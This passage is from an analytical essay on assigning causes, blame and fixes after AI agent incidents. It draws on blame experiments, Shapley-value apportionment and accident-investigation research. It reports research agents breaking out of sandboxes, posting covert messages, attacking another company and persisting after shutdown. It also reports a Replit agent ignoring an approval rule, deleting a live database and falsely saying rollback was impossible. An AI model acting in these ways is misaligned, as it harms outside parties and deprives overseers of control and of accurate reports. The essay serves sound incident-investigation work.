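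The second study varied how much the AI decided. The user either ordered the hack or asked only for money in the first two conditions. In the third, the user mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI then pursued money and power for its own purposes. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people, although the group sizes they report (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162.

| What the AI decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | d | Blame: user | Blame: AI | d |
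|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 82 | 62 | 0.52 | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| The means | 51 | 80 | 0.69 | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 0.58 | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

Ratings of foreseeability followed the same pattern (d = 0.73, 0.66 and 0.61). Ratings of the AI as a cause changed most when it began choosing the means, and letting it choose the goal too made no significant difference. When the user ordered the hack, participants thought the loss was about as likely without the user as without the AI, but they rated the user as much more of a cause, so they evidently weren't just applying the but-for test.

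For the third study, 160 new participants read versions with the roles reversed, in which the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Setting these beside the second study shows how people rated a human and an AI in the same role:

| Role | Cause rating if human | Cause rating if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out the order | 84 | 62 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
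| Decides to hack, and does it | 93 | 80 |

The human scored higher in every role. In the reversed stories, the human hacker also scored higher than the AI instructor, with d = 0.67 when the AI had ordered the hack. When the AI had asked only for money, the paper reports d = 0.28, but its test statistic implies a d of about 1.8, which fits the very large gap in the ratings much better.

The fourth study, with another 160 recruits, added the developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Although the developer was far from the hack, participants rated it about as causal as the user who ordered the crime or the AI that chose the crime itself. Whether the developer had ignored its tests or never run them made no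 significant difference. Compared with the second study, adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's.

In the last study, 160 people read about an AI made of two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, participants rated the tool as more causal than the language model (78 against 69). They gave the user only 25, compared with 51 in the second study, where the AI was a single system. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's rating also fell, from 80 to 69, but 69 is the score for the language model alone, and the tool's 78 is almost as high as the whole AI's earlier 80.

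That finding is a problem for anyone who writes careful incident reports. Separating the model from the scaffold is good engineering, but it may roughly halve how much of a cause the user appears to be, even though the user's actions are the same. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because it comes from comparing different groups of recruits, and those in the last two studies were about eight years older on average. All five studies also asked lay people, not investigators or judges, about the same invented crime.

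### The argument over "rogue" agents

After the Hugging Face attack, people who agreed on most of the facts disagreed about which cause to put first. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that the company's decisions should come first. They call the incident a case of "AI model hazards", their term for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards that a company can answer for. They describe a 64-day sequence that began on 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw the message board, and ended well after the attack. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and inference on 25 July, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

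They warn that an investigation that begins with the model's behaviour "risk[s] building the company's defense for it", because it presents the incident as novel and unforeseeable. Their argument is strong for the restart of 7 July. By then OpenAI staff had already seen agents use a message board, reach the internet and compromise Artifactory. The agents' tendencies were a known condition, rather like oxygen in the factory, and the new event was the decision to run them again. A regulator can also give orders to a company but not to a model.

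But Nguyen and colleagues go further and write that model outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. Training is one of those processes, so their claim is no reason to leave the model's behaviour until later. OpenAI went back through what the agents had written and done, and learned that training had rewarded them for probing off-limits systems. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach. If those reports are right, one of the most important management decisions is hard to find without studying the model. The emphasis on safeguards also leaves out how much the attack rate differed between models in AISI's simulated scenarios.

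Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) are less confident and think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, also objects to the phrase "going rogue", because it treats the agents' autonomy as the cause. Singh doesn't deny that the agents made choices. Singh and Samir Passi call the freedom that a company gives an agent "delegated discretion", and Singh argues that whoever delegates it remains responsible for its limits. For Singh, the main failure was organisational. A researcher could see an odd transcript, a security system could detect suspicious credentials and an infrastructure operator could notice a service fault, but nobody with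 the authority to stop the work put these together. Singh compares the restart to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that each decision to accept a problem before that disaster made the next problem easier to accept. This pattern explains the restart better than carelessness does, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents were inclined to break into another company.

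Explaining why an agent misbehaved takes people who study model behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour, how training and deployment produced them, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, since researchers who look closely have mostly found benign explanations.

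METR found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. A hole in a sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it would risk its own score to help other agents. A company that fixed every hole in its sandbox would still have agents with those motives, and might sell them to customers whose sandboxes are less secure.

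OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports METR on the motive. It names cheating by looking up solutions as a primary motive, but adds that many agents kept attacking because of the mistaken belief about the scorer.

An account of motives does not explain why the evaluations were running on 8 July. Because of the limits on its investigation, METR could not answer that question or trace where the motives came from.

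OpenAI's technical report attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. If the attack needed all three, then each is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and calling one of them the root cause would be arbitrary. But whether the confluence was rare and unexpected is a separate matter, and the evidence that it was is poor. The same three factors had already occurred together during training in May. Before the attack, METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, quotes a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee says that related incidents "have been happening for a while". OpenAI also chose the tasks and the reasoning budgets, and the word "confluence" makes those choices sound like chance events.

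The forum post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the technical report quotes almost no reasoning from the models and none from employees. Quoting both would have helped each side of this argument.

The word "rogue" may do less damage than its critics fear. In his letter, Blumenthal refers to agents "going rogue" and then asks how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages the agents had posted on public websites. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published the day the technical report came out, led with the company's failures. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants who read about an AI that chose to commit a crime still held its developer responsible but were lenient toward the user. So talk of autonomous agents may deflect little blame from a company like OpenAI, which was both developer and operator, but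 could deflect more from an operator that runs somebody else's model.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and its makers by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. She developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts concentrated on the operators and pilots.

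In the deleted-table case, the obvious person to name is the employee who asked for some tidying. At OpenAI, it would be the on-call staff who gave the advice on 27 June. A report meant to blame management could easily end up blaming those staff, because their decision is the most visible human one in the timeline. According to Singh, they were looking at one part of a problem that nobody saw in full.

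The experimental evidence for a crumple zone around agents is mixed at best. People did rate a human as more causal than an AI in the same role, and they put most of the blame on the user who ordered the hack, though that user deserved it. But when the user made an innocent request and the AI chose the crime, they blamed the AI more, and adding a developer moved blame further from the nearest human. In earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, but blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision on a farm.

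None of the five studies tests the situation that worries Elish, where someone is nominally in charge but can't realistically intervene. With AI agents, that person might be an employee who must approve hundreds of commands an hour. Elish's cases also concern what companies, inquiries and newspapers write, which an online survey can't measure. The crumple zone is therefore a good reason to check how much control a person had before naming them first, but it is not yet an established pattern in agent incidents.

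### Stating the basis and the chooser

More than one choice of lead cause can be defensible, so the summary should say who wrote it and why they chose the one they did. For the deleted table, the operator might write, "We name the production credentials first because narrowing them was the only change we could have made alone that would have saved the table." Readers can then see that the operator left out the supplier's broken promise because the operator couldn't have fixed it alone, not because it didn't matter.

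The report should choose its lead cause to suit the decision the reader has to make. For a regulator considering OpenAI's conduct, the restart of 7 July is the better choice. For someone deciding whether to release a successor to the research model, the better choice is the training that rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour.

A report that says who chose the lead cause should also name everyone who influenced the choice. OpenAI selected the lead causes in its own report, and METR discloses that it edited its own text for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Choosing a lead cause is a decision about emphasis, so that disclosure should appear beside the summary.

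## Deciding whether to divide causation into shares

Some readers want a percentage for every party, such as 40% of the cause for the model, instead of a single lead cause. Du and Chen mention insurers pricing a loss, regulators demanding an explanation, and vendors whose component has been blamed.

The tests for factual causation don't divide a loss into shares. In the deleted-table case, removing either the model's failure to check (V) or the production credentials (C) would have prevented the whole loss, while removing any one of the other four contributors would have prevented none of it. The six effects therefore add up to 200% of the loss.

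*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem for two steps of an agent's run that cause a failure only together. If the investigator holds one step at its bad value while testing the other, each looks fully responsible and the effects add up to about 2. If the investigator instead lets the other step vary, and it usually goes well, each looks irrelevant and the effects add up to about 0. To get a total of 1, somebody has to choose one of several rules for dividing the effect.

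### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from elections. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, every vote is a cause of the victory under the Halpern-Pearl definition, but each voter seems less responsible than in a 6–5 win. Their measure for a cause is:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contributor became decisive. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6.

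V and C were each decisive as things stood, so both score 1. The employee's instruction (T) becomes decisive only after one change, taking the removal request out of the system prompt (P), so T scores 1/2. P, the missing confirmation step (G) and the reviewer setting (R) also score 1/2.

These scores add up to 4, so they can't be shares. They measure how close each contributor came to being decisive, and one contributor's score can be high without making another's low.

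The scores also depend on which variables the causal model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's version of the rock-throwing story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw scores 1/2 if the model includes only who threw, and 1 if it also includes whose rock hit. In the deleted-table case, adding the approval that the scaffold never requested to the causal model raises G from 1/2 to 1 and lowers R from 1/2 to 0.

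Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given what it believed beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose the operator knew that the model checks in 98 of 100 such tasks and that everything else needed for a loss was in place. The operator's degree of blame for the credentials is then 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. That seems far too lenient if the table was vital, because the formula leaves out how much was at stake. Chockler and Halpern say that moral judgement must also consider a party's intentions and the alternatives it had.

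### The Shapley value

Shapley values do add up to the whole. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), economists first used them to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who earned it together. To apply the method to a loss, we set all six contributors to 0, then switch them one at a time to 1 in some order. The contributor whose switch brings about the loss gets all the credit for that order. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

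Six contributors can come in 720 orders. T completes the loss only if V, C and at least one of G and R come before it and P comes after it:

| Already switched on before T | Orders |
|---|---|
| V, C, G | 3! × 2! = 12 |
| V, C, R | 3! × 2! = 12 |
| V, C, G, R | 4! × 1! = 24 |

That makes 48 orders, so T gets 48/720 = 1/15. P, G and R get the same by symmetry. V and C each get half of the remaining 528 orders, which is 264/720 = 11/30.

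Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to a case in which three firms poison a salmon pond. The fish die if the pond receives more than 75 units of chemicals. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each, so the large polluter and at least one small polluter are needed to kill the fish. Under the but-for test, only the large polluter caused the deaths, but the Shapley value assigns it a 2/3 share and each small polluter 1/6.

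No other rule satisfies all four of these conditions, which Ferey and Dehez think suit the law:

- The shares add up to the whole harm.
- A party that never makes a difference pays nothing.
- Parties in identical positions pay the same.
- If there are two separate harms, dividing them separately or together gives the same totals.

Different measures share names, so readers should check which one a report means. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses "degree of responsibility" for a Shapley value rescaled so that the values add up to 1. T's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2 in one literature and 1/15 in another.

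### Regrouping the contributors

Suppose the developer owns V, the scaffold supplier owns P and G, and the operator owns C, T and R. Adding up the Shapley values by owner gives:

model = 11/30 = 37%

operator = 11/30 + 1/15 + 1/15 = 50%

scaffold = 1/15 + 1/15 = 13%

We could instead treat the three parties as the players and switch on everything a party owns at once, which leaves only six possible orders. The loss occurs once both the model and the operator are on, so switching on the model triggers it in three orders and switching on the operator does in the other three. The model and the operator each get a share of 1/2, and the scaffold gets 0.

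The scaffold's 13% came from orders in which the system prompt was switched on before the employee's instruction, or the missing confirmation step before the reviewer setting. Those orders disappear when the operator is treated as one player. No loss can occur until the credentials are on, and the employee's instruction and the reviewer setting now come on with them, so the system prompt and the missing confirmation step add nothing.

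Both calculations are correct. The first assumes that each of the operator's three decisions could have been right or wrong separately, and the second is based on what would have happened if the operator had got all three right.

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) shows an advantage of grouping in explanations of credit-scoring models: a group's share doesn't depend on how somebody records the details inside the group. A total of individual shares does. If the investigator replaces C with two necessary conditions, that the credentials reached production and that they allowed deletion, the operator's total rises from 50% to 64% although the operator did nothing more.

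But grouping makes the shares depend on ownership. If the operator had bought its reviewing system from a fourth company, and that company had chosen the setting, the model and the operator would each get 5/12 (42%), and the scaffold supplier and the fourth company would each get 1/12 (8%). The supplier's share would rise from zero because of a contract it had no part in.

| Method (rounded figures) | Model | Operator | Scaffold | Reviewing company |
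|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of responsibility, rescaled to add up to 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | – |
| Shapley, six contributors added up by owner | 37% | 50% | 13% | – |
| Shapley, the same with the credentials split in two | 28% | 64% | 9% | – |
| Shapley, three parties as players | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Shapley, four parties as players | 42% | 42% | 8% | 8% |

A variant called the Owen value, which Chen and colleagues also describe, divides each party's share among its own contributors. These parts must add up to the party's share, a requirement that *Necessary players and values* (2024) calls the "quotient game property". With three parties, the Owen value gives the credentials 7/18, the operator's other two contributors 1/18 each, and P and G nothing. T and P made the same request of the same model, so it's hard to see the difference between T's 1/18 and P's 0 as a fact about causation.

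### How courts divide a loss

Courts routinely assign percentages, which may be why readers expect them from investigators. Under comparative fault, a court reduces or divides damages according to how much each party was to blame. The legal scholar Sobelsohn traces the doctrine from a few early American statutes to England in 1945 and then to 44 US states.

The apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* is a response to that spread. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, describe its process as apportioning first by causation and then by responsibility. The causal step works when the harm comes in parts. If one agent deleted two tables and another deleted three, the court can divide the loss on the facts alone. The loss of a single table can't be divided this way, so the court has to compare the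 parties' responsibility. Ferey and Dehez argue that a weighted Shapley value matches the two steps, but a court would still have to set the weights.

One party can be more to blame than another and still have a smaller causal share. The scaffold supplier promised a confirmation step and never provided one, so a court that accepted the omission as a cause could assign it a large percentage of the fault. A developer whose model checks 98 times in 100 might not be at fault. Yet if the parties are the players, the Shapley value assigns the supplier nothing and the model half.

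British courts weigh "causative potency" as well as blameworthiness, so their percentages only partly reflect blame, and they are imprecise. In *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a 13-year-old stepped out from behind a school minibus and a car going too fast hit her. The trial judge put her share of the responsibility at 90%, the first appeal court reduced it to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50% by three votes to two. By then, nobody disputed the trial judge's findings of fact. Lord Reed wrote that no court can reach an apportionment "which is demonstrably correct", and called the exercise "somewhat rough and ready".

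Part of the difficulty was that the driver had breached a duty to somebody else, whereas the girl had neglected her own safety, and Lord Reed saw no common scale for the two. An operator that sues over its own deleted table is in the girl's position. The comparison is harder still when one side is liable without fault, as a manufacturer can be under the EU's new product rules. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, argues that courts can avoid this problem by comparing causes instead of fault, partly by judging how similar each counterfactual situation is to what happened, but those judgements also require a choice of comparison.

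### Where shares are useful

An all-or-nothing finding on causation isn't enough to determine how much each party should pay. A company that has had to pay the full amount under the EU rules, for example, will want any other liable companies to contribute. Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for such contribution claims. Insurers face a similar problem when different policies cover the operator and the developer. In both cases, an agreed rule can be useful even if it's somewhat arbitrary, provided the parties know the rule and the grouping before the incident.

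Shares may also help a company that tracks many incidents. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) ran scripted payment procedures in a simulated financial system where messages could arrive late, out of order or not at all. For one procedure, message faults accounted for 59% of the average loss and the procedure's own decisions for 17%. The rest would have occurred even with the best realistic procedure. A company with figures like these would probably look at its messaging before replacing the agent. Language models might behave differently, since Sharma's procedures always do the same thing in the same situation.

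Sharma avoids the word "share" because the amounts can be negative. One hasty procedure did slightly better with message faults than without them (−7%), because missing a message sometimes prevented it from acting on that message when it shouldn't have.

The experiments also show how leaving out a variable shifts its share of the loss to the ones included. Sharma planted message faults in 365 episodes and ran a method that could test only the agent's own steps, which attributed all $114,383 of the resulting loss to the agent. An incident report that divides 100% among the model, the scaffold and the operator likewise assigns them the share of anyone it leaves out, such as the Hugging Face users who had exposed their credentials.

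### What the percentages hide

A share is a bad prediction of how much loss a fix would prevent. Someone who reads that the scaffold was 13% of the cause will expect a better scaffold to prevent about 13% of the loss. But correcting both of the scaffold's faults would have prevented none of the loss, while narrowing the credentials, whose share was 37%, would have prevented all of it.

The earlier replay example, with invented deletion rates for a careless model and a careless prompt, is worse. The rate was 60% with both faults and 3% with neither, so there are 57 percentage points to divide:

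| | If either fault is enough | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Model's Shapley value | 27 points | 28.5 points |
| Prompt's Shapley value | 30 points | 28.5 points |
| Deletion rate after fixing only the model | 57% | 6% |
| Deletion rate after fixing only the prompt | 54% | 6% |

The shares are almost the same in the two columns, but one fix solves most of the problem in the second column and very little of it in the first. An investigator who has run all four versions should report the four rates, which give all the information in the shares and more.

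*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises another objection, that the Shapley value may give the most blame to whoever contributed most to the task. In agent incidents that will often be the model, since it carries out nearly all the steps.

Shares also take a lot of computation to calculate. In Sharma's tests, dividing the loss among individual messages took about 280 replays per episode. Finding the smallest set of messages whose repair removed the loss took about two, and that set is usually what an engineer wants to know.

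*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* makes the more modest claim that such numbers can rank causes, even if the values mean nothing in themselves. For the deleted table, both measures rank V and C above the other four contributors, which is reasonable. The ranking of the parties is less reliable, because the model and the operator tie under one grouping but not the other.

### Conditions for printing them

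An incident report needs shares only if a reader has to divide money or compare many incidents. If it includes them, it should give the method and formula, each variable with its alternative value and owner, and whether the method divides causation among contributors or parties. It should also give the result under any other grouping that a party could reasonably propose. If a party has a share under one grouping and none under another, as happens with the scaffold, a single percentage would mislead.

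Each percentage also needs the but-for result beside it. For the deleted table, the entry for the scaffold might read: "Shapley value 13% with six contributors, 0% with three parties; correcting the scaffold alone would not have saved the table."

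## Moving from causes to fixes

After an incident, people mostly fix whatever the report names as the cause. If the finding on the deleted table is "model error", the developer retrains the model or the operator switches to another one. If it is "missing check", the supplier adds a confirmation step. If it is "operator error", the company trains the employee or writes a rule about clean-up tasks. Each finding describes a real problem, but the fixes differ greatly in how many similar deletions they would prevent.

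### Investigators find what they look for

Accident researchers studied this problem in hospitals, railways and other industries long before AI agents existed. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators, looking at their assumptions about how factors combine to cause an accident, the kinds of factor they covered, and the steps of an investigation. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, which roughly means chains of events that combine with hidden weaknesses. The causes investigators found reflected the assumptions they started with, and each cause then typically became a specific problem to fix.

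If an investigator's checklist covers prompts, tools and the model's reasoning but not management decisions, the fixes will probably be limited to prompts, tools and models.

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, compared railway accident reports from three Scandinavian countries. They regard the stopping point as arbitrary because it depends on the investigator's ideas about accidents and on the method used.

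More time doesn't necessarily lead to a wider search. In 2010 a heart patient died in a Swedish university hospital, hours after a shortage of beds had led doctors to move the patient to another intensive care unit. Three bodies investigated:

| Investigator | Time taken | Length of report |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own organisation | 4 months | 14 pages |
| The health regulator | 24 months | 18 pages |
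| The national accident authority | 33 months | 81 pages |

Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, found that three investigations of the same death all blamed departures from normal practice that were close to it in time and place. This is only one case, but it's a reason not to assume that a longer report covers earlier causes.

Investigators sometimes name a cause because a fix for it is available. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) reports interviews with 22 Swedish investigators from several fields. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those with a practical remedy already available. Most of the obstacles the interviews revealed were more like the organisational problems behind accidents than errors of reasoning. An operator that can edit a system prompt in an afternoon but can't retrain a model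 has a similar reason to stop investigating at the prompt.

### From personal causes to weak fixes

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, studied 300 investigations of very serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. By their classification, 47% of the contributing factors concerned the people involved and only 19% concerned the organisation. In 32 investigations, people were the only factor. They also graded the recommendations, rating a fix as stronger the less it relied on people changing their behaviour. Only 6% were strong, such as a change to the records system that blocks unauthorised edits, while 43% were weak, such as training.

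Bowditch and colleagues conclude that the focus on individuals led to the weak recommendations. That is plausible, but they didn't match each factor with its recommendation, so their figures show only that a focus on individuals and weak recommendations were both common.

A Hong Kong study, *Our first review*, gives more direct evidence. Investigators who named staff behaviour as a root cause generally recommended discussing the incident at a meeting, re-educating the staff or holding a one-off training session. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after an unclear conversation between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended telling other staff about the incident, but never explained what had been unclear.

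Retraining a model is more promising than retraining a nurse, because a developer can test the new model thousands of times before anyone relies on it. A system prompt instruction to be careful is closer to the hospital's training session. It may help, but the model can still ignore it. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit instruction not to attack.

### What CAST changes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) as an alternative to looking for a root cause. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Some person, organisation or device was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and the investigator asks why that didn't work. For each of these controllers, the investigator works out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information it had.

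Walsh and Schulker (2025), two data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the method to AI in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They first reviewed 100 incidents from a public database. The same seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards kept recurring, and they concluded that none of these was specific to AI. They then analysed one incident in depth, in which a health system used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The Black patients enrolled were much sicker than the white ones, which suggested that the algorithm was scoring Black patients too low.

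The analysis followed CAST's five steps:

1. **Collect the basic facts.** The loss was injury or death, and the hazard was that high-risk patients did not get into the programme. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk entered automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation.
2. **Map who controls what.** Engineers trained the algorithm on old insurance claims, administrators approved it, and the algorithm and the doctors enrolled patients.
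3. **Examine each controller.** The engineers had used future costs to stand for medical need, partly because they had no better measure. The administrators had approved a system whose workings they couldn't see. The doctors trusted the scores and had similar biases.
4. **Look for flaws in the whole structure.** The algorithm had a lot of authority, and nobody received feedback on how well it worked in use. The administrators and doctors had social and medical knowledge that the engineers lacked.
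5. **Plan improvements.** Walsh and Schulker recommended involving medical experts in the design, predicting something closer to need (such as the number of chronic conditions), publishing anonymised results, and trying other ways to divide the work between doctors and the algorithm.

If the report had listed the cause as "a biased algorithm", the only fix would probably have been the new prediction target. The health system would still have had no way to notice the next problem.

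Walsh and Schulker also question the popular fix of putting a person in charge of the decision. Giving doctors the final say works only if they don't share the algorithm's bias. The reviewer setting in the deleted-table case is a more extreme example, since a reviewer who approves everything adds nothing to the model's judgement.

CAST would also draw attention to missing feedback in the deleted-table case. The operator didn't know that the scaffold never sent approval requests, and the supplier didn't know that the operator's system would have approved them all. A monthly drill, in which somebody asks the agent to delete a dummy table, would have provided this feedback, though none of the six contributors in the loss equation points to that fix. The first drill would have revealed the missing confirmation step and, once the supplier had added it, the next would have revealed the reviewer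 setting.

A method that looks at the whole system doesn't guarantee stronger fixes, though. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven root-cause reports from an English mental health trust with seven written after the trust adopted a systems-based method (not CAST). The new reports recommended more changes to the organisation, but the share of recommendations that were administrative, such as updating a policy or reminding staff of a standard, rose from 82% to 89%. The sample was small and the later incidents were all deaths, so the increase may mean nothing, but there is no sign here that the new method by itself produced stronger fixes.

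### Counting what each fix would prevent

Suppose 1,000 clean-up tasks lead to 20 deletions of tables that somebody still needs. That is the 2% error rate used earlier for the model in the deleted-table case. The other conditions stay the same unless the fix changes them:

| Fix | Calculation | Deletions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 0.02 | 20 |
| Taking the request out of the employee's task | 20 × 1, because the system prompt still asks | 20 |
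| Retraining that cuts the model's error rate tenfold | 20 × 0.1 | 2 |
| A confirmation step with a reviewer who approves everything | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| A confirmation step with a reviewer who catches nine in ten | 20 × 0.1 | 2 |
| Credentials that can't reach production | 20 × 0 | 0 |

A cause is therefore not always a good place to intervene. The employee's instruction was a cause under the NESS test, but changing it would not save any tables. The model's failure to check and the credentials were both but-for causes, but a realistic improvement to the model would still leave two deletions, while narrower credentials would prevent them all. The but-for test assumes a model that always checks, which no developer can promise.

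A fix can also work on something that wasn't a cause. Under one of the earlier analyses, the reviewer setting did not cause the loss, because the scaffold never sent a request. But if a confirmation step is added, that setting determines whether 20 deletions remain or two. Missing backups don't cause deletions either, but good backups would turn 20 permanent losses into 20 interruptions.

Combining retraining with the good reviewer gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 deletions per 1,000 tasks, or one in 5,000. This assumes that the reviewer still catches nine in ten of the retrained model's mistakes. If the remaining mistakes involve tables that also look unused to people, the reviewer might miss all of them, leaving two deletions per 1,000 tasks, the same as retraining alone.

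The reviewer's success rate is also hard to maintain. If every task produces one request, the reviewer reads 1,000 requests, of which 980 are harmless. If the reviewer gets bored and catches only half of the other 20, ten deletions get through. Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

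The figure of zero deletions with narrower credentials may also be too low, because someone still has to clean up the production database. If an employee takes the agent's list of unused tables and deletes them without checking it, all 20 deletions happen anyway. Before recommending narrower credentials, an investigator should find out how the company will get the work done without the agent's access.

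### Replit's changes after July 2025

Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying out the product. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that the agent admitted breaking an instruction not to proceed without human approval. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back.

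Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes mainly to the platform, although an investigator who relied on the agent's own account would have called the incident a model error. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss the code but not change it.

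These were good choices. Separating the databases, the fix in the last row of the table above, works even if the model's behavior doesn't improve. The planning-only mode replaces a written instruction, which the model had ignored, with a limit that the software enforces. Neither change makes the agent more likely to follow instructions or to report its actions accurately, so a customer who connects it to an outside service could still have both problems there.

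### Causes and fixes in the 2026 reports

The reports on the summer's incidents list both causes and fixes, so we can check whether the two match. Most of them do, but several don't:

| Report | Item | Named as a cause? | Fix listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ways out through shared services | Yes | Yes: tighter network isolation and hardened services |
| OpenAI | Messages between agents | Yes | Yes: training against messages from unverified channels |
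| OpenAI | Impossible evaluation tasks | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Very large reasoning budgets | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Synthetic training data | No | Yes: stronger filtering |
| AISI | Open internet access without live monitoring | Yes | Yes: network controls and real-time monitoring |
| AISI | Misconfigured task prompts | Yes | Yes: checks that tasks are solvable as intended |
| AISI | No instruction against misusing the internet or deceiving people | Yes | No |

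OpenAI names impossible tasks as one of three factors behind the models' behaviour, but its plan of action doesn't include checking whether evaluation tasks are solvable. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, yet the plan doesn't limit reasoning budgets. These omissions may be justified, since OpenAI values persistence and uses hard tasks and large budgets to measure what its models can do. If the sandbox holds, an agent that gets stuck can't hurt anyone outside. But the plan then depends heavily on containment, and OpenAI could have explained that choice.

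The synthetic-data filter, by contrast, applies to training material that models generate, and OpenAI doesn't report that any of this material contributed to the incident. The filter may still be a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI found and fixed a cause.

OpenAI's plan also includes clarifying who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its restoration. This suggests a cause that is missing from OpenAI's list of three factors. The clarification would be directly relevant to the restart of 7 July.

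AISI named the missing instruction as a contributor, but its lessons don't include adding one, although that would take almost no effort. Even if containment has to work however the model behaves, a clear instruction can reduce how often agents try to get past it.

According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI's technical report highlights five possible factors, including the safeguards AISI had disabled. AISI has not said it will leave those safeguards on, presumably because it wants to know what the models can do without them. When a test requires a dangerous condition, the fix has to be made elsewhere, such as in the network controls. AISI also can't retrain another company's model to be less single-minded, so the developer has to fix that.

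Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators address the two most obvious gaps. Evaluators should confirm that each challenge is solvable, and every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network limits. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A misconfiguration can make the claim false, as it did in Anthropic's own incidents, but the instruction would still apply.

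Anthropic also describes a large effort to strengthen its internal security, most of which had begun before July. It says internal security did not contribute to the incidents it reported that month. The work is worthwhile protection against other risks, but it shouldn't count as a remedy for those incidents.

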